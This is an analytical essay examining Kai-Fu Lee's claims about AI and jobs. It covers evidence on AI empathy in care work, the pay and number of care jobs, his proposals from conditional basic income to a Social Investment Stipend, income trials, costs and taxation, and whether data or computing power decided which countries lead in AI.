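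Lee now reserves accountability for people. A company cannot usefully punish software, so someone has to answer to the board for what the software does. In a People's Daily essay, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026), he describes managers who use AI to reason through strategic decisions and then decide themselves. He writes that a new start-up might have no middle management, with 70–80% of the core team each directing AI workers and being responsible for a business result. The need for accountability protects the jobs of people at the top, but a firm needs fewer people to take responsibility for a strategy than it once needed to work one out.

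### Can software make people feel cared for?

Lee told the TED audience that AlphaGo felt no happiness when it beat Ke Jie, "and certainly no desire to hug a loved one". He then treated compassionate work as safe from automation. This conflates three claims: that AI feels nothing, that it cannot make people feel cared for, and that people will insist on a human.

AlphaGo almost certainly felt nothing, and nobody has a reliable test for feeling in newer systems. But whether AI can feel matters less for employment than Lee supposed, because software could meet the usual health care definition of empathy without feeling anything. That definition is understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 protocol for a review of the research.

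Experiments can test whether AI makes people feel cared for, and so far the results have mostly gone against Lee. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared written replies to real patients' questions. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot more empathetic than the clinicians. The two exceptions both involved dermatologists. When the review pooled 13 studies, ChatGPT's average empathy score was 0.87 standard deviations higher than the humans'. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

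The setting of these studies was very different from that of Lee's doctor at the bedside. The raters all judged text, and none of them was the patient who had asked the question. The results also varied enormously between studies, and 14 of the 15 measured empathy with unvalidated scales. The length of the replies may explain part of the gap, since in one study ChatGPT's brief replies did not score significantly higher than the clinicians'. Many of the human replies came from doctors answering strangers on internet forums, probably in a hurry.

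AI's lead in rated empathy shrinks when the human writers are better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between clearly labelled human and AI replies. When undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, participants rated the AI's as more empathetic by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. The lead fell to 0.18 points against a selection of highly rated writers and trained crisis responders. In the last of the four experiments, people described events from their own lives and returned later to read a reply, and the AI led by 0.26 points.

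### Will people insist on a human?

Lee has more support here. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose the human reply 57–62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the perceived source in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. Those who were told that a person had written it found it more empathetic and supportive, but they rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

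Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the difference was close to zero when the reply mainly showed understanding, and larger when it expressed shared feeling or concern. Many participants also chose to wait for a human rather than take an immediate answer from AI, and some would wait just to have a person read their story without replying. This is about as close as an experiment has come to Lee's view that people value care partly because another person gives it.

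But the preference can change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study, and fear of judgement was one of the main reasons. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned 944 people to a five-minute text chat with either an AI or a human, regardless of their choice. People generally rated the AI above the human only if they had chosen the AI. Yet afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

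A five-minute chat might not have a lasting effect, so the same team ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is awkward for Lee's proposal to employ millions of new carers and companions. They would all begin as strangers to the people they looked after, who might by then be used to confiding in software.

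There is also some evidence about health. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI programme, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Average anxiety scores fell from 7.2 to 6.3 in the AI group and rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups. Lonely students used the AI roughly twice as much as those who were not lonely. However, group therapy did no more for anxiety than the waiting list, so it was a weak comparison, and a good individual therapist might have done better than the AI.

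The evidence on Lee's example of a companion for elderly parents is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 review, found only three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. They showed no significant benefit, but the margin of error was so wide that a large benefit and a large harm were both possible.

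Together, the studies suggest that compassion protects some jobs much better than others. In 2017 Lee expected "a big demand" for social workers to answer hotlines for people who had lost their jobs. Hotline workers talk at a distance to strangers who often fear being judged, and AI seems to do best in those conditions. A carer who helps someone out of bed is safer for now, but mainly because robots are clumsy.

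Lee's latest version of the argument is easier to defend than the one in the TED talk. At Peking University he said that AI cannot replace work in which people build trust and affection with one another. His examples were nurses, teachers, tour guides and people who sell property or serve large clients. He said people will feel for "a long time" that such work should happen face to face. This argument depends on what customers want rather than on what machines lack, so better software alone would not refute it, but a change in customers' preferences could.

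### Are there enough of these jobs, and do they pay?

In the Blueprint essay Lee claimed that new service jobs could replace "many, if not all" of the half of jobs that automation would destroy. He did not estimate how many such jobs there would be, but gave examples, including a chef who cooks organic meals in clients' homes and a "season changer" who redecorates their closets four times a year. He judged other people's ideas more strictly, and in the same essay dismissed retraining factory workers as plumbers because the numbers would be "infinitesimal". By August 2026, however, he was using plumbing as an example of work that would be hard to replace with AI.

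In 2020, Lee cited a World Health Organization projection that the world would be short of 18 million health workers by 2030. The WHO has since lowered this to about 11 million. Lee had written in TIME that AI could displace hundreds of millions of jobs within about 15 years. Even if AI displaced only 200 million people, 18 million vacancies would absorb 9% of them, and 11 million would absorb less than 6%. The projections also measure how many workers are needed, and most of the shortage is in poorer countries that cannot afford to hire the health workers they already lack.

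Lee's case looks stronger when care work includes education and social care as well as health. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that if governments doubled their investment in these three areas, there would be 269 million more care jobs in 2030 than in 2015. That is on the scale of the job losses Lee feared. But the estimate depends on this enormous increase in spending, and many of the jobs would require years of training.

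Pay is at least as serious a problem. American home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 in 2024, compared with about $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Loan officers, whose replacement was Lee's main example, earned roughly twice as much as the aides. Lee acknowledged in 2020 that society gives care work too little respect and pay. His proposals could make the pay worse, because wages would tend to fall if millions of displaced people applied for these jobs.

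Calling care work love may not help carers, and feminist writers objected to that language long before Lee used it. Silvia Federici opened *Wages Against Housework* (1975) with "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." She argued that praising care as a natural expression of love makes it easier not to pay for it. Paid carers face a milder version of this problem. In *Wages of Virtue* (2002), Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre found that American care workers earned less than people in other jobs, even after allowing for education and experience. One explanation they considered is that people who enjoy helping others will accept lower wages. Lee wanted to fill the new jobs with such people, so decent pay would probably have to come from outside the market. By September 2018 he was proposing that governments provide it.

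## How did Lee propose to share the wealth, within countries and between them?

Lee wanted governments to tax the companies that profit from AI and give the money to people whose work AI had replaced. He has kept this position since 2017, but he has changed the payment's name, the conditions for receiving it and the status of the work people would do in return.

### From conditional basic income to a government salary

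In June 2017 Lee called his scheme "a conditional universal basic income". Recipients would have to show financial need and either train for a job or commit to a certain number of volunteer hours. The scheme resembled ordinary welfare with a work requirement, not a UBI in the usual sense, although volunteering such as mentoring at an orphanage would count as work. Lee expected tax rates to be high, because the government would have to support most people and would lose the income tax they used to pay.

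By October 2017 Lee had begun criticizing UBI. In the WorldPost essay he wrote that Silicon Valley's leaders were projecting their own personalities onto displaced workers. A founder with skills and contacts might turn a modest income into a company, but a truck driver would more likely move to another job that soon disappeared too. Lee instead offered five "imperatives", starting with a guarantee of food, shelter and basic health care. He required nothing in return for that guarantee, and said only that governments should consider paying volunteers. In MIT Technology Review in February 2018, he more harshly called UBI a convenient way for those who gain from AI "to sit back and do nothing". That charge is strange because somebody has to pay for a UBI, and Lee's own plan would have the same people pay.

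In September 2018, Lee proposed a Social Investment Stipend, "a respectable government salary" for care work, community service or education. His examples included home schooling, helping a disabled friend, recording old people's memories and taking classes that turn a hobby into a career. He no longer mentioned financial need. He conceded that some form of guaranteed income might be necessary, but wanted people to contribute something in exchange, as a sign of commitment to one another.

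| Date | Proposal | Who would receive it | Duty in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Conditional basic income | People in financial need | Training or volunteering |
| October 2017 | Guaranteed subsistence, perhaps with pay for volunteers | Anyone without food, shelter or basic health care | None for subsistence |
| April 2018 | Careers in "labors of love" | Not stated | Care, such as accompanying old people |
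| September 2018 | Social Investment Stipend | Workers displaced by AI, and perhaps others | Care, community service or education |
| December 2026 | Transfers funded by taxes on AI wealth | Displaced workers | Not stated |

In June 2017 Lee proposed welfare for people who volunteered, and fifteen months later he proposed a salary for much the same activities. Both schemes required recipients to contribute, which was Lee's main disagreement with supporters of UBI. He may since have relaxed this requirement. Ganglani reports that in December 2026 Lee proposed taxing the wealth AI creates and redirecting it to displaced workers, and mentions no condition. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, describes this as a displacement and retraining fund, but Lee does not mention retraining in the remarks Ganglani quotes.

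### Should the money come with conditions?

Supporters of UBI have a good answer to Lee. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght suggested giving every adult $1,000 a month. Ramzanali summarises their reasons in *If Robots Come for Our Jobs*: existing programmes miss some people, means tests carry a stigma, and conditions take away people's control over their lives. Ramzanali preferred better retraining and income insurance.

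In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner add that a condition on payments cannot make people better off if they choose what is best for them. Someone who would have cared for a parent anyway gains nothing from the requirement, and someone who would have done something else loses. Unconditional money also helps workers bargain, because they can leave a bad job without losing the payment. Lee would reject the premise that people choose what is best for them, because he thought those raised on the old work ethic would suffer if nobody needed anything from them, even if they had freely chosen to stay at home.

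*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not spend more time on childcare or earn significantly more degrees. Their well-being improved in the first year but then fell back to the control group's level.

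The German trial's results were more favourable to UBI. It gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 others, according to Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *Study design*. Recipients did not leave work or significantly cut their hours, and they gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, family and friends, as Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (2025). Their mental health and sense of purpose improved, and Kasy and Lehner write that much of the gain lasted after the payments ended. A small shift towards part-time work cost the state about €90 a month per recipient in lost revenue, or 7.5% of the payment.

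The American results support Lee's view that cash alone would not lead to much caregiving or retraining, but the German results count against his claim that cash cannot help people feel useful. Recipients in both countries could find jobs and knew the money would stop after three years, so neither trial can show how people would live on a permanent payment when employers no longer wanted them.

An Austrian experiment comes closer to Lee's proposal. In Gramatneusiedl, a small municipality near Vienna, officials guaranteed a job to residents who had been out of work for at least nine months. Nearly everyone offered a job accepted. Kasy and Lehner found large improvements in social contact, daily structure and recognition, and no evidence that the scheme displaced private jobs. It cost the public about €220 a month per participant after savings on benefits and other income, while participants'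 income rose by €153.

Kasy and Lehner conclude that governments should provide both a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who need what work provides besides money. This would preserve most of what Lee valued without making anyone depend on volunteering to pay their rent. It also resembles his October 2017 list, which began with guaranteed subsistence. A job guarantee worked in one Austrian municipality, but it is unclear whether one could employ tens of millions of people.

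### Who would decide what counts as care?

In 1996, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" very similar to Lee's stipend. It would go to people who worked, studied, volunteered or cared for dependants, and to those too sick or disabled to work. Lee's stipend, by contrast, would not go to people with ordinary jobs.

In *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007) tried to write the rules for such a payment. A simple rule might require ten hours a week of listed activities, such as caring for a parent. It would exclude someone who cares for a neighbour and encourage people to found worthless charities to qualify. A rule that covered any "socially valued activity" would leave officials to decide what society values. A long table of approved activities would avoid some of these problems, but few claimants would understand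 it.

The government would also have to check that people had done the activities that qualified them for payment. Employers keep payroll records and colleges keep enrolment records, but nobody records who spent time with a parent. Officials could visit homes, which would be intrusive, or believe what people told them. De Wispelaere and Stirton describe a "trilemma": a government can check loosely and end up with something close to a UBI, recognise only activities that are easy to verify and end up with ordinary workfare, or pay for a very large inspection system.

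Lee did not say which he would choose. He wrote that the requirements "wouldn't be designed to dictate the lives of citizens", so his proposal would probably have ended up close to UBI, but with more paperwork. There is still a case for his approach. Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, argues that a payment with conditions could meet unmet social needs better than a basic income that let people choose their own activities. The American trial, in which time spent on childcare did not rise, is consistent with that.

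Limiting the stipend to workers displaced by AI would also require someone to decide whether AI caused each job loss. That could be hard to judge if, for example, a bank closed a branch because its customers use an app and its head office uses a language model. The United States had a similar scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. While it was still running, Ramzanali recommended extending its more generous benefit to everyone who became unemployed, partly so that nobody would have to prove the cause.

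### What would the stipend cost?

Lee never published a budget, so the following is only an illustration. Assume a US labour force of about 170 million, displacement of 40% and a stipend of $30,000 a year:

170 million × 0.40 × $30,000 = $2.04 trillion a year

The stipend would take about 37% of federal revenue, which the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July estimated at $5.48 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year. Without new taxes, the stipend would also roughly double that year's deficit, which was $1.99 trillion according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

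The stipend would cost more than five times what corporate income tax now raises in a year. Receipts from the tax fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That implies receipts of about $270 billion for those months, or $360 billion a year at the same pace.

But today's tax receipts are a poor guide to an economy in which software has replaced 68 million workers. If each had earned about $49,500, the American median in 2024, employers would save roughly $3.4 trillion a year in wages, and the stipend would cost about 60% of that. In this sense Lee's plan would be affordable if his forecast came true, although the government would also lose the taxes on those wages.

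Taxing the savings would be difficult. AI suppliers would take part of them as fees, and competition would pass another part to customers as lower prices, which a tax on profits could not capture. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Gates suggested taxing robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A token tax would raise money even from a company that made no profit. It would also discourage automation, which is Gates's aim but has generally not been Lee's.

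### Would the winners agree to pay?

In a Language Log post comparing Lee with Norbert Wiener, the linguist Mark Liberman thought that some readers would find Lee's remedy naive. He saw no clear reason why the richest 0.01% should become more benevolent than they already were. Wiener had been just as doubtful in 1950, writing that nothing in the industrial tradition would stop an industrialist from making a quick profit and getting out before the crash. Liberman thought revolt was a real possibility and listed 1848, 1871 and 1917 among the years that people might relive.

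Lee could reply that taxes do not depend on benevolence, but governments have to be willing and able to collect them. Lee had treated China and the United States as equally capable of taxing their AI companies, whereas a writer for Inside Higher Ed doubted that the United States was willing and able to do it. The writer thought the main issue was how power is distributed among the people who control AI, and argued that China had harnessed its companies to the state while American corporations were escaping national constraints and facing a weak government.

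Recent American tax policy supports the doubt. Corporate tax receipts fell by 26% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributes to a 2025 law that let companies deduct more of certain investments. Servers generally qualify, so the government was collecting less from companies while they spent heavily on AI. Congress might behave differently if 40% of workers had lost their jobs, since most of those workers would still vote.

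### Why Lee expected most countries to depend on two

In June 2017 Lee thought only the United States and China would have enough successful AI companies to pay for his scheme. He reasoned that a company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The company can also hire better engineers, who improve the product further. He said Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent already benefited from this cycle. He expected the American companies to dominate rich countries and the Chinese ones to win most developing markets.

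Other countries would then have displaced workers but few AI profits to tax. Lee thought they could avoid poverty only by becoming economic dependants of whichever country supplied most of their AI. They would receive welfare payments in return for letting that country's companies keep profiting from their users. Population growth would make their position worse, because most of the additional people would be unemployed.

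Lee explained the threat to poor countries more fully in a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in September 2018. China had developed through cheap factory labour and India through call centres and routine software work. If AI could do both kinds of work for less, rich countries would bring that work home, and other poor countries could not start developing in the same way. He no longer mentioned welfare from a parent nation. He advised poor countries to build up tourism, culture and care, and to send their best mathematics students to leading AI universities. His list of human-centred industries also included hotline call centres, although he had just written that AI would take over customer service.

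Lee's column includes a good objection to his own argument that companies with more data build better products and so collect still more data. He wrote that a lending program trained on American credit reports would be useless in Ethiopia, where borrowers have no credit cards. Data collected in one country may therefore give a company little advantage in another, which leaves room for local firms.

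He also claimed, citing the consulting firm PwC, that the United States and China would get 70% of the $15.7 trillion in wealth AI would create by 2030. PwC's 2017 study, *Sizing the Prize*, projected that share for China and North America together. The $15.7 trillion was additional GDP, much of which would reach workers and consumers, so the study does not show that AI companies would keep the money.

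### Did data decide who won?

Lee thought China had a large advantage in data. In MIT Technology Review he wrote that it had three times as many mobile phone and internet users as the United States, and that they used their phones for nearly everything. Shared bicycles produced 30 terabytes of sensor data a day from 50 million rides, about 300 times the American amount. In the TED talk, Lee called data "rocket fuel" for AI. He said Chinese people had made $18.8 trillion in mobile payments in a year, more than the country's GDP.

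Bicycle data helps a company decide where to put bicycles, but it did little for the language models that came to dominate AI. Those models learned mostly from public text, which a company could collect without already having users. OpenAI was not among Lee's seven companies, and it had far less user data than Facebook or Tencent when it released ChatGPT in 2022. The loop does not explain how OpenAI got ahead, though it may have started working since then, because a company can use hundreds of millions of conversations to find where its model fails.

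Computing power explains more. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the best way to use more computing power is to increase a language model's size and its training text together. Data still matters, but a laboratory without enough chips cannot use all the text it has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and that money had never been a problem. Lee's company, 01.AI, stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and began selling services built on DeepSeek's models.

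Lee was broadly right about which two countries would lead. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China 15%, though these shares are rough because the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. But chips matter more than Lee allowed, and this changes who profits. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have AI profits to tax, even though neither has a popular chatbot.

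DeepSeek also weakened the link between making a good model and controlling its users. In January 2025 it released R1, a model close to the best American ones at the time, and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company in Ethiopia can run such a model on rented machines and train it further on local loans, without paying DeepSeek or sending it any data. Open models reduce the company's dependence on others but don't end it, because it still needs chips and the strongest American models cannot be downloaded.

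Europe has used public money to try to reduce its dependence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI, and has since expanded its plans. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models. These efforts could free European companies from American cloud providers, but the new centres will probably run mostly on American-designed chips.

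### Has any country made the bargain?

No country appears to have accepted welfare payments from the United States or China in exchange for access to its AI market. American policy has mostly moved away from sharing wealth with other countries. Canada planned to collect a 3% tax on what large technology companies earned from Canadian users, which would have been a modest way for a country without its own AI giants to share in their profits. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada dropped it within days. The United States also closed its main foreign aid agency that summer.

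The United Arab Emirates made a deal for American AI in 2025, but the money flowed in the opposite direction to Lee's forecast. The country gained access to advanced chips and agreed to invest in American data centres. An offer by OpenAI in India was slightly closer to what Lee described. In November 2025 the company began giving Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, which brought it users and their conversations. But a chatbot subscription provides far less than a welfare system, and the Indian government did not have to promise anything in return.

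In 2017 Lee thought most countries would be unable to fund their own welfare from AI profits, but he has since narrowed that forecast. In December 2026 he said that taxing AI wealth to support displaced workers "can work for most countries", but that poor ones would be in trouble because they "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax". A poor country could tax the AI services its companies buy, much as it taxes other imports, but it would have less to tax than a rich one and might face opposition from the US government, as Canada did.
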